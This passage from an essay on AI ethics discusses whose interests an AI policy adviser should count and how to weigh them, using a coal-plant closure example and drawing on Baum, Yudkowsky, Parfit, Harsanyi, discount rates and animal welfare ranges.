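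Kumar and colleagues compare model judges with experts and crowd workers. Agreement with experts would show that a model can apply a professional's criteria for a good reply, and it could save a great deal of labour. But an expert reading a transcript, like a model, sees only what was typed, and participants in Suh's study often commented on expectations they had never typed.

### Whose impression the scores record

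Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The ratings in these studies are reasonably valid measures of expressed empathy, but they are much weaker evidence of cognitive empathy or concern for the patient's welfare, because a warm reply can misread the patient or contain a dangerous mistake. Howcroft and colleagues point out that the harm from bad medical advice could outweigh any benefit from empathy. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, likewise argue that appropriate language and accountable care need to be assessed separately.

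Every machine score described here records how replies seem to one reader or how that reader feels afterwards. This leaves another gap when decisions affect many people. Six of the seven statements in Suh's scale refer to "me" or "my", and the seventh concerns the chatbot's relationship with its user. The CARE measure likewise concerns one patient and one doctor. The fitter at the coal plant could give an AI adviser 50 out of 50 even if it had never considered the child with asthma. Only a test of how the system chooses between people would reveal that omission.

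One participant in Suh's study told the chatbot about their guilt and heartbreak over suing their sister. The chatbot apologized, said it couldn't help and suggested a mental health professional. The participant fairly criticized this as answering a cry for help with "I can't help you". But a chatbot that comforted the participant and then helped draft a ruthless claim against her could have received the top score on all seven dimensions, because nobody would have asked for the sister's view.

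## Whose interests count

In law, someone has standing if they may take part in a court case. Writers on AI ethics use the word for those whose interests or views a decision procedure takes into account. The fitter at the coal plant has standing with the government's adviser if what happens to him can change the recommendation. It is less obvious whether standing should extend to people across the border, the company that owns the plant, people born in 2110, or the fish in the river that supplies the cooling water.

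### Three decisions for designers

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single ethical view for an AI system to follow. Designers sometimes propose following society's views to avoid imposing their own, but the result depends on three decisions: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how the system finds out what those views are), and aggregation (how it combines them).

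One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car. Driving fast suits the people inside, while driving more slowly saves energy and pollutes less, which suits almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, a large difference across all the world's cars. If the car learns its speed from its occupants, it gives standing to them but not to the people who breathe its exhaust, even if no engineer decided that pollution doesn't matter.

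The other two decisions also affect the car's speed. Suppose the owner is an environmentalist who drives fast. Her driving would suggest that she wants speed, while her answers to a questionnaire would suggest that she wants to save energy. Either could be taken as her real view. For aggregation, Baum gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene by messaging it repeatedly. Giving each person one vote might have prevented this.

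An AI system cannot work out whose interests count just by asking society, because choosing whom to ask already requires an answer to that question. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting for it. The people who are consulted first can later include others, but this may take a long time. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in federal elections in 1959 and approved it only in 1971.

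People can also tamper with society's values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines someone who kills everyone with rival ethical views. A system that follows the values of everyone currently alive would then adopt the killer's. To rule this out, designers need a standard that doesn't come from the survivors' values.

Baum is right that designers can't avoid these decisions. But consulting people can still reduce how much designers impose, as he accepts, and some starting points may be better than others. For example, Anthropic made a decision about standing when it asked Claude to be considerate to the other side in a negotiation but not to represent that side's interests, and people can argue about whether it was right.

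### Having a say and being taken into account

The car in Baum's example learns people's views. A system can also consider their interests, meaning what is good for them, whatever they think about it. Baum separates the two because people don't always value what is good for them, and often value other things as well. The fitter might believe that the plant should close tomorrow for the sake of the climate, even though he would lose part of his pension. An adviser that asks only what he wants will miss his financial interest in delaying the closure.

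Some beings have interests but no relevant views. A cow or a baby, for example, has an interest in not being in pain but no opinion about transport policy. Neither can have a say, but a decision procedure can still take their interests into account.

Many common reasons for denying someone standing apply only to their views, not their interests. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, as Baum notes, and countries generally don't let them vote because they lack the judgement to choose a government. That may be a good reason not to ask a six-year-old when to close a power station, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the station does to her lungs.

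### People in other regions

Wind can carry the plant's smoke across a border. But the regional government pays for the adviser, and its own residents pay its taxes and vote in its elections, so it seems natural that the adviser should put those residents first, as a lawyer puts a client first.

The philosopher Robert Goodin gave a different reason in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He held that everyone's interests matter equally but are better protected when each government looks after particular people, just as patients do better with their own doctor than when every doctor briefly sees every patient. This justifies some partiality without assuming that foreigners matter less. It also limits that partiality, since a government may give its own people more help but may not seriously harm foreigners to benefit them.

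Whether a government may favour its own people therefore depends partly on whether it is helping them or harming others. It can reasonably spend its retraining budget on local workers, but it is much harder to justify sending smoke over a neighbouring country's farms on the grounds that the farmers there can't vote. International law has recognized this since the Trail Smelter ruling of 1941. Fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in Washington State, and the tribunal ruled that no state has the right to use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. A farmer on another continent whose harvest depends on the climate has a similar complaint, though she could never trace her losses to a single source.

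Ignoring foreigners' interests can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two neighbouring regions each have a coal plant. Closing a plant early costs its own region 10 and brings each region cleaner air worth 7. An adviser that considers only its own region calculates 7 − 10 = −3 and recommends keeping the plant open. If both regions follow such advice, they each miss the gain of 7 + 7 − 10 = 4 that closing both plants would bring. The regions could also agree to close both plants by treaty, so this doesn't prove that advisers must count foreigners' interests, but they would still need to recognise how each plant's pollution affects the other region.

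A human official works for one government, but the same language model may advise both the region with the plant and the region downwind. Neither is obviously the model's own country, and it would be strange for the developer's country to get priority in a dispute between two others. A government could instruct the model to put its residents first when dividing benefits. But the model should give both governments the same estimate of the harm abroad, because favouring one's own people does not change how many of the neighbours fall ill.

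### Firms and industries

The company that owns the plant may say that closing it early would harm the coal industry. Shareholders, workers, customers and the owners of the café across the road would each bear some of that harm. If the government compensated all of them so well that none was worse off, and the company then closed down, it is hard to see who would still suffer a loss.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organizations have beliefs and aims of their own, which can't simply be inferred from those of their members. For example, a board can adopt a policy that no single director favours. But having an aim doesn't imply having a welfare. A chess program aims to win, and nobody thinks it is worse off when it loses. A company can have a view, but unlike a cow, it has no interests beyond those of the people it affects.

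Treating the company as one more party can also distort the result, because the adviser may count the same money twice. In the earlier example with equal weights, the company's 6, the child's 3 and the fitter's −10 came to −1, so the adviser recommended waiting. If the company's 6 is profit that goes to its shareholders, and the adviser also lists the shareholders separately, the total becomes 6 + 6 + 3 − 10 = 5, and the adviser recommends closing at once.

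Someone from a mining town might object that an industry provides more than wages. It also preserves skills built up over generations, and sometimes a way of life. Losing these would be a real loss, but a loss to people, including children who would have grown up with them, and an adviser can count it that way. The adviser also has good reason to listen to the company, which probably knows better than anyone how long the grid could manage without the plant.

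Companies, however, seldom have trouble being heard. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose two more years of operation would bring the owner $20 million and cost two million residents $15 each, or $30 million in total. The owner will pay for a lobbyist, but no resident will give up a day's work to save $15, so the smaller interest gets more lobbying. Trade unions overcome this problem for members such as the fitter, but not for the agency cleaner who never joined. Baum points out a related bias in markets, which give more weight to the values of wealthier people.

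An adviser that learned what people care about from the letters they send would absorb these biases, and anyone could easily add to them. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a federal regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced millions of them. Language models can now word each fake letter differently. The adviser would do better to treat a letter as evidence about what someone stands to lose than as a vote, so that the five-hundredth copy of a letter about asthma would add nothing to the first.

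### People who do not exist yet

A decision about coal also affects people nobody can consult. The economist Stephen Marglin, whom Baum quotes, took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of society's present members. This is plausible for views, since people born in 2110 can't vote now, but it doesn't show that the government may ignore their interests.

Baum thinks that relying on people alive today to look after others' interests works fairly well for children, whose parents invest heavily in their success, but leaves distant generations at much greater risk. He cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found discount rates from −6% a year, which makes later gains count for more than present ones, up to infinity, which makes them count for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.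 A system could therefore formally include future people's interests but discount them so heavily that they barely count. At 5% a year, one death today counts for as much as about 2.3 million deaths 300 years from now.

Future people also raise a puzzle that no other group does. Suppose governments keep their coal plants open for another thirty years, and a woman born in 2110 lives through failed harvests and dangerous summers. Her life is hard but worth living. Closing the plants would have changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. After a few generations, these changes would have spread to nearly everyone. If the plants had closed, the woman would never have been born, so keeping them open did not make her worse off than she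 would otherwise have been, even though it seems obvious that the governments harmed her.

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One response is that nobody born in 2110 has a complaint, but few people can believe that this makes it all right to ruin the climate. Parfit thought we should stop looking for a particular victim. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. That explains what is wrong with keeping the plants open, but it doesn't cover choices that change how many people will live, and Parfit never found a theory of those that satisfied him. Other philosophers still look for a victim but revise the idea of harm, so that someone can complain of being born into dangerous conditions even if the only alternative was not to be born. But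 if the woman is glad to be alive, it is odd for her to complain about a decision without which she would never have been born.

An adviser normally estimates how well each person would do under each option. It can't do this for people born a century from now, because different people would be born under each option. Following Parfit, it could instead compare how well the valley's residents in 2110, whoever they are, would do if the plant closed early or late. The problem doesn't arise for people who are already alive. A baby born this year would be 84 in 2110, and has an ordinary complaint if the summers by then are deadly.

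Somebody still has to say what future people need, and since no one can survey or observe them, Baum concludes that a proxy may be the only method. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies, reviews how they make decisions and publishes recommendations. The first commissioner campaigned against a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to know how much the commissioner's campaign mattered. Proxies are also easy to abolish, because the people they speak for can't protest. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and did not renew it when its term ended in 2006.

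A government could use a language model to represent future generations, and the model could do this inexpensively and without breaks. But it would draw on what people have written so far, so it would mostly repeat what we imagine our descendants will want. Any proxy, human or machine, is more reliable about interests that nearly all people share, such as clean air and enough food, than about the views of people in 2110. Those views may surprise us as much as ours would surprise people of the 1940s.

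### Animals

AI ethics has paid animals very little attention. In *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse (2023) found no mention of animals in 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics. They found some discussion in seven of more than 200 papers and books, and in only one of 72 statements of principles, the Serbian government's. The welfare of conscious machines, which may not exist, came up far more often.

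The usual argument for including animals is that sentience, or the ability to feel, gives a being interests. *Beyond humans* retells an example of Peter Singer's: it makes no sense to talk about the interests of a kicked stone, because the stone feels nothing. Kicking a person matters because it hurts, but kicking a dog hurts too. If the pain is the reason not to do it, the victim's species seems no more relevant than the country the victim lives in. Language and abstract thought matter a great deal for having views, but they aren't needed to feel pain.

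It is not always clear which animals are sentient. Baum called the research on fish inconclusive, though he also cited a study that found anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 has since gone further, covering all vertebrates as well as crabs, lobsters and octopuses. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough for an animal's interests to count, much as Bradley and Saad do for AI systems. That sounds right for fish, but it may also bring in enormous numbers of insects, which makes it urgent to decide how much weight each insect's interests should get.

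AI already affects animals directly. Brian Kateman, in the Los Angeles Times' *The real AI nightmare*, reports that large meat and fish producers, including Tyson Foods and Mowi, have begun experimenting with systems that feed animals, monitor their growth or control them with sounds and electric shocks. A system that aims only to produce meat cheaply will treat a pig's pain as a problem only when it slows the pig's growth. Baum adds that a robot that learns its values from the farm's management won't take pity on an animal, as a farmhand might. He also describes a better possibility, in which robots learn from the livestock as well and find ways to treat them better without producing less food. Tse (2025), in *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, likewise regards chatbots and robots as a setback for animals, but one that could still become a step forward.

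Owning a tool doesn't entitle its owner to ignore the interests of others. A van's owner may not run over someone's dog with it, and cruelty laws already limit what farmers may do with their own tools and animals. Many people would object that AI systems should serve humans because humans build and pay for them, but this proves little if it rests on ownership. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* adds that leaving animals out is not a neutral choice, because developers who train a model to avoid racism but not to consider animals have decided that it can ignore animals' interests.

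The objection is stronger as a claim about democracy. If most voters are content with factory farming, a company that builds a machine to oppose it is overriding them. Moret answers that democracy should include everyone a decision affects, animals as well. But a voter who doesn't already think animals count is unlikely to accept this, and the company would still be imposing its view on him.

How much this matters depends on what the machine can do. Kateman wants AI to act in the interests of all sentient beings, and accepts that it might abolish zoos, ban animal testing, or destroy some ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. He quotes Singer as saying that it would still be a good outcome if a superintelligent AI sometimes put animals' interests above ours. People who disagreed with such a machine couldn't stop it, so they have good reason to want a veto before anyone builds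 it. An adviser on the coal plant is much less worrying, because the government would still make the decision. Plants of this kind often kill fish when they draw in cooling water, and send the water back warmer than it was. If the adviser reports this and counts it in favour of closing, the government can still give more weight to the fitter's interests.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

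*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known proposal for a machine that nobody could overrule, tries to leave these questions to humanity. It suggests that the first superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were "more the people we wished we were".

Yudkowsky explains the idea with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without helping him, since he would have asked for B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in this fuller sense. The machine would model how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection, and act where the results agreed. In the original design, a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of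 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Within two days of writing this, Yudkowsky doubted that such rules should be included from the start.

The proposal appeals to people who distrust one another. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building such a machine, and what advice they would give him. Neither side would want the other's values built in, whether those of the Qur'an or those of an American atheist. But each might accept a machine that extrapolated the whole world's wishes, because each expects that better-informed people would agree with him. Yudkowsky also says that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

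Still, Yudkowsky has to say whose wishes the machine extrapolates, and he chooses the people alive when it starts. If a majority of their extrapolated volitions want to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, they can do so in the next round, much as Swiss men extended the vote to women by referendum. But he admits that an extrapolated 80% might vote to exclude the other 20%. He won't write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks he would get at least three out of every ten rights wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the machine off.

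Baum also doubts that more reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who thought very carefully about procreation and concluded that it is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. This shows that reflection can lead to terrible conclusions, but one philosopher is weak evidence about what everyone would conclude. Yudkowsky's machine would also act only where people's wishes agreed.

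A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, written largely by Yudkowsky, says that the proposal is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligent machine. It also explains how animals could be safe without being in the group whose wishes count. Once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly objected should be enough to prevent it. This is more plausible than the failure of vegetarians to stop factory farming suggests. They are up against billions of people who like cheap meat, and a superintelligence could presumably make meat without using animals.

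But a procedure that gives power to minorities with strong wishes can also give it to cruel ones. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees with Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one such procedure, in which groups bargain over the future and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as 1, the random choice of dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, slightly worse than nothing. They would give up every good thing in the future to avoid it, so the 1% can demand whatever they like. Yudkowsky takes this as a decisive reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback, though other procedures may not have this flaw.

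### Extrapolating the wishes of animals

Moret thinks it is a mistake to make animals depend on humans' good will. He imagines a machine that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it, or only those of men. After enough reflection, the executive might come to care about everyone equally, and men might come to care equally about women, but we would still reject both machines because that might not happen. Moret rejects a machine that extrapolates only humans' wishes for the same reason, and he thinks the risk is greater because we already treat farm animals far worse than most men treat women. He therefore proposes to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being, including any digital minds that can suffer.

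The comparison is a good argument for protecting animals directly, but a less convincing one for extrapolating their wishes. The men's machine ignores a woman's views about how the world should go, but a squirrel, which wants food and safety, has no views about ethics for a machine to improve. Moret says the machine could model a squirrel with greater mental powers, but concedes that we have no idea what such a squirrel would want. Its opinions might depend more on how the machine enhanced it than on anything in the original squirrel.

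In Moret's scheme, the machine serves those alive at each moment and counts future beings, including any its actions create, only once they exist. He has good reason for this, because a machine that served whoever would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those, and ignore everyone else. But under his rule, people born in 2110 have no standing when coal is burned before their birth. Until they are born, they depend on the good will of those already alive, which is what he objects to in the case of animals.

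One objection is that including predators would mean including their violent wishes. Moret answers that their victims would be included too, and that few wishes are as strong as the wish not to suffer terribly. Another worry is that ants or dust mites would outnumber everyone else and dominate the outcome. In an online discussion, Moret agreed that this could happen if the machine simply did what each creature wants now, but thought it much less clear if the machine first extrapolated their wishes and looked for agreement among them. This reply is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on the part of the process we understand least.

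Moret doesn't claim that anyone should try to build this machine. A design that nearly worked might create huge numbers of digital minds and fail to detect their suffering, and people who opposed the plan might react in ways that left animals worse off than before. A simpler design would work out what humanity would want on reflection, but also count the interests of every sentient being. It would count an animal's pain directly, as animal welfare laws do, without guessing what the animal would think on reflection. Its designers would then have decided in advance that animals' suffering counts even if humanity would disagree. Yudkowsky wanted to spare programmers that kind of decision, but he made one himself when he chose to start with living humans.

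## Comparing and combining the interests of groups in conflict

Suppose the designers have decided that everyone the coal plant affects should count, including the animals in the river. The adviser still has to recommend a closing date, and the groups' interests conflict. The table gives invented figures for how much each group's welfare would change if the plant closed now rather than later.

| Group | Change in welfare |
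|---|---|
| Coal workers | −100 |
| People in the downwind region | +40 |
| People alive in 50 years | +90 |
| River animals | +30 |
| Sum | +60 |

An adviser that maximizes total welfare would close the plant now, even if it ignored the animals, because the other three figures add up to +30. But adding the figures makes sense only if a unit of welfare is the same size in every row. If the workers' loss is twice the listed figure when measured on the scale used for everyone else, the sum is −40, and the plant should stay open.

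The adviser might learn from the workers' choices that they mind losing their jobs ten times as much as losing a month's overtime. But that ratio is the same whether the two losses are scored as 100 and 10 or as 200 and 20, so the choices can't show which scale is right. Setting the scale requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one individual gains or loses more than another.

### Robbins's objection

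Economists used to make these comparisons freely, especially when they wrote about taxes. They argued that the more you have of something, the less you value a little extra, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted that people value extra units less as they have more, but rejected the conclusions about rich and poor. The claim he accepted compares what one person gets from different uses of his own money, and shows nothing about how his satisfaction compares with anyone else's.

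Robbins thought no test could supply the missing comparison. We can find out whether A prefers tea or coffee by asking him or watching what he orders. But asking A and B won't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a man from another civilization who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. We could call this hateful, but we couldn't refute it. The economist Francis Edgeworth, whose work on taxation Robbins was criticizing, had made a similar claim in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he linked men's privileges to a supposedly greater capacity for happiness.

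Robbins wanted governments to go on making interpersonal comparisons, though people often think he wanted them banned from public life. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he called political calculations that don't treat people as equals "morally revolting" in most cases. He asked only that economists admit that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction comes from ethics, not science. The Mises Institute, which publishes Mises Wire, promotes a school of economics that rejects interpersonal comparisons altogether, so it had no obvious motive to make Robbins sound milder than he was.

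In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) thinks that Robbins and his followers greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utility between people. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you will probably consider which of your friends would enjoy it most, and you will often have a good idea of the answer. You could be wrong, but that possibility doesn't make your judgement meaningless.

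Harsanyi's reply works well for ordinary pains and pleasures. Someone who claimed that a burn hurts a lower-caste child a tenth as much as it hurts his own would have to explain why similar nerves, screams and scars go with such different pain. Robbins would point out that he could still reject this evidence, but people can reject almost any evidence. The evidence is much weaker on whether a loss is 100 or 200. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a partial ranking, which settles some comparisons and leaves others open. An adviser using one could be confident that the fitter loses more from an early closure than a resident loses from a spoiled view, but not of the sum in the table, because it turns negative once the workers' loss exceeds 160.

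### Changing places in imagination

Empathy seems an obvious way to get the missing comparison, since a person who could really enter into two other lives could say which of them was going worse. Edgeworth had put fellow-feeling into a formula. He supposed that someone whose own utility is P, and who cares about another person with utility Π, tries to maximize:

P + λΠ

He called λ the coefficient of effective sympathy. It is 0 for an egoist and 1 for someone who cares about the other as much as about himself, and it has the same role as the welfare weights in an AI system's objective. But the formula assumes that P and Π are in the same unit. A man who gives his neighbour's utility a weight of 0.5 may care half as much about the neighbour, or he may care equally and have measured the neighbour's utility in units half the size. He would behave the same way in either case, so we can use λ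 to describe how strongly people respond to each other, but not to measure how much anyone stands to gain.

Harsanyi's method tries to remove the partiality. An observer who wants to judge the closing date:

1. imagines having an equal chance of being each of the individuals affected, with that individual's tastes as well as circumstances;
2. estimates how good each of those lives would be if the plant closed now, and if it closed later;
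3. averages the estimates for each date;
4. chooses the date with the higher average.

As long as the number of individuals is fixed, the date with the highest average also has the highest total. The method improves on the simulated robot that changed places with a cat but took its own reward with it, because Harsanyi's observer leaves his own tastes behind. To estimate another person's utility, he uses what Harsanyi calls an extended utility function:

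utility of person i = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Aᵢ stands for the person's circumstances, and Rᵢ for the inherited traits, education and experience that explain why people in the same circumstances fare differently. V stands for the psychological laws that connect the two, which are the same for everyone. Harsanyi admits that we know very little about V and have to use rough estimates. He expects these to be wrong most often for people whose culture is very different from ours.

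Even a good judge of character would struggle to get numbers out of this exercise. Offering a person gambles is one way to measure differences in welfare within his own life. If the fitter has no preference between half his pension for certain and a coin toss for all or none of it, then going from none to half matters as much to him as going from half to all. The economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that such answers only show how he feels about gambling. His answers also don't show how his gains compare with anyone else's. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, explains that Harsanyi proposed conversion ratios to put everyone's utility into a common unit. Critics reply that putting people on one scale doesn't show how strongly each of them feels. A common scale of this kind sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, so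 a man with a mild preference about tea would count for as much as a man fighting for his life.

Arrow suggested a more modest use of the imagination, which he called extended sympathy. It means making judgements such as "it is better to be the apprentice with a new job than the fitter without a pension". These judgements compare levels, meaning how well off people are, but adding up interests requires comparing differences, meaning how much people gain or lose. Harsanyi shows that comparing levels can sometimes be enough. Suppose that the fitter with his full pension is exactly as well off as a downwind resident with healthy lungs, and that the fitter with no pension is exactly as well off as that resident with asthma. Then losing the pension harms the fitter as much as asthma harms the resident. If we can also measure differences in well-being within each life, these two matches let us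 compare any gain or loss to one with any gain or loss to the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water let us convert Celsius into Fahrenheit. But it is hard to find two matches that people agree on.

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) starts from the same act of imagination but denies that it discovers anything. His "empathetic preferences" are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Under mild conditions, an exchange rate between the two people's units of utility can represent these preferences. Binmore thinks people learned to set such rates within families, where evolution favours caring about a full cousin's survival an eighth as much as one's own. He believes that outside the family, people unthinkingly copy the rates from those they admire.

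Because the exchange rates come from the surrounding culture, Binmore expects them to reflect who has power in it. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he predicts that they will drift until a "fair" division gives each side roughly what it could have got by hard bargaining. This may explain well how people come to agree about fairness, but agreement of that kind is a weak justification. Binmore notes that even Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves. A language model that learned its exchange rates from human writing would presumably learn many that reflect power in this way.

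All of these methods are hard to apply to the carp in the river. Harsanyi wasn't sure he could tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoyed it, and a carp is much less like us than they are. We don't know which traits to list under R for a carp, or whether V covers carp at all. Extended sympathy does slightly better. Being unconscious is presumably neither good nor bad for anyone, so it gives us one match between a carp and a person, but we need two, and nobody knows what would supply the second. On Binmore's theory, the carp would get no weight because it can't bargain, retaliate or be admired, and the same is true of people who will be alive in fifty years but aren't yet born.

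Gandjour discusses an alternative by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, who noticed that an observer can't imagine acquiring some attributes without becoming someone else. For example, a person born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC. Adler's observer therefore stays himself and asks which outcome he would want for the other, out of sympathy. He can easily want a carp to have clean, cool water. But Gandjour argues that this method, too, can only rank outcomes, not measure how much better one is than another. An observer could therefore use sympathy to include the river among the things that matter, but not to establish that its gain is 30.

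### Weights already in use

Economists, governments and charities can't wait for philosophers to settle this, so they have adopted weights of their own. The most influential is the discount rate, which makes a gain count for less the later it comes. At a rate of r a year, a gain 50 years from now has a present value of:

gain ÷ (1 + r)⁵⁰

The table shows what this does to the decision about the coal plant.

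| Yearly rate | Future people's gain of 90 counts as | Sum with animals | Sum without animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0 | +60.0 | +30.0 |
| 0.1% | 85.6 | +55.6 | +25.6 |
| 1% | 54.7 | +24.7 | −5.3 |
| 1.5% | 42.8 | +12.8 | −17.2 |
| 3% | 20.5 | −9.5 | −39.5 |

The sum stays positive up to a rate of about 2.2% if the animals are included, but only up to about 0.8% if they are not. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether the plant closes.

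Two of the rates come from a well-known dispute in climate economics. The Stern Review, written by Nicholas Stern for the British government in 2006, discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to account for the chance of human extinction. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% in his climate model of the time to match how people save and invest. In the example, an adviser using Stern's rate would recommend closing the plant whether or not it counted the animals, while one using Nordhaus's rate would recommend closing it only if it counted them.

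Both men discounted money much faster than welfare, using a standard formula:

rate for money = rate for welfare + η × growth in consumption per person

The second part reflects the expectation that future people will be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar, and η sets how much less. Stern's figures gave 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, and Nordhaus's gave roughly 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. An adviser should not apply the rate for money to a figure that already measures welfare, because that would discount future people's gains twice for their being richer. At 5.5%, their gain of 90 would shrink to about 6.

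As Nordhaus argued, if a government spends a million dollars on a project that earns 1.4% a year when it could have earned 5.5% elsewhere, it leaves future people poorer than it needed to. That is a reason to pick better investments, but it doesn't show that a child's asthma matters less because the child was born later. We also can't infer how much people may discount somebody else's pleasures from how impatient they are about their own.

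Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, do something similar between regions. Some climate models divide the world into regions and add up their welfare. In these models, a dollar does more good in a poor region, so the highest total would come from moving income from rich regions to poor ones until everyone had about the same. To prevent this, the modellers multiply each region's welfare by a weight that rises with its income. In a common version, a region four times as rich gets four times the weight. If the people downwind of the coal plant have a quarter of the income of the people around it, their gain of 40 counts as 10. Without discounting, the sum falls to +30 with the animals and to zero without them.

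In their defence, the modellers say that they want to find an efficient climate policy, and that no government will agree to redistribute the world's income through one. Elizabeth Stanton objected in 2011 that the weights build existing inequality into the results, where few policymakers will notice it. The models are also inconsistent, because they treat a dollar as mattering less to rich people who live in the future but not to rich people who live in another country. Governments sometimes use the opposite weights at home. The 2022 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to judging public projects, sets η at 1.3, so an extra pound counts about two and a half times as much when it goes to someone with half the income.

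The most developed figures for animals come from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that published estimates of "welfare ranges" in 2023. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at a given moment, with a human's range set at 1. These estimates are meant to supply the second match that extended sympathy lacks. The researchers listed traits that might indicate richer or more intense experience, such as responses to pain and signs of anxiety, checked which species show them, and allowed for the chance that a species feels nothing. Their middle estimates were 0.33 for chickens, 0.09 for carp and 0.06 for salmon.

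These figures are extremely uncertain, and the range for salmon runs from zero to about 0.5. If the +30 for the river animals assumes the middle estimate for salmon, the same clean water would be worth nothing at the bottom of the range and about 275 at the top. The top value would outweigh everything else in the table, even at a discount rate of 3%. Counting traits also can't show that a species with half the traits feels half as much. Still, anyone who refuses to choose a number usually ends up using zero, which is a much bolder claim about salmon than 0.06.

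Nobody can defend a single set of weights, so an adviser that reports only "+60" overstates its certainty. It would be more honest to report the weights at which its recommendation changes. For example, it could tell the government that closing now is better unless the workers' loss is more than 1.6 times the estimate, or unless officials discount future welfare by more than 2.2% a year. This would make it clear to officials that they still have to compare the groups' interests themselves.

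### Sums, priority, votes and bargains

Even with perfect weights, a government might not want to maximize a sum. A sum of −100 could mean that a thousand workers each lose a tenth of a unit, which they would hardly notice, or that four families each lose 25 units and never recover. A rule based only on the sum treats these two outcomes as equally bad.

Rawls proposed giving priority to whoever is worst off. This rule compares how well off people are instead of how much they gain or lose. For example, if we treat each group as one person, the workers' welfare might be 180 with the plant open, the downwind residents' 120 and future people's 60. Closing the plant would change these levels to 80, 160 and 150. The lowest level would rise from 60 to 80, so the rule favours closing. If the workers started at 150 instead, closing would leave them at 50, below the current lowest level of 60. The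 rule would then favour keeping the plant open, even though each group would gain or lose the same amount as before.

A softer rule gives extra weight to those who are worse off without ignoring everyone else, for instance by adding the square roots of the levels. In the second case, that total rises from 30.9 to 32.0, so the softer rule would close the plant after all. Strict priority also fails badly when animals are included. If the best possible life for a carp is worth less than a hard life for a person, carp are always the worst off, and strict priority would have the government spend its whole budget on the river. The softer rule also favors carp, but less strongly.

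Voting appears to avoid comparisons, since nobody has to measure anything. If each of the four groups had one vote, closing now would win by three to one. If only living people voted, the larger population would win, however little each of its members had at stake. Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose that there are three options and three equally large groups of voters:

- The downwind residents would most like the plant to close now, then in two years, then in ten.
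- The workers prefer two years, which would see the fitter to his pension, then ten, then now.
- The taxpayers prefer ten years, then now, then two, because running the plant for even two more years requires a repair that would take ten to pay for itself.

Two out of three groups prefer closing now to closing in two years, two prefer two years to ten, and two prefer ten years to now. Whichever date the government picks, a majority would prefer another.

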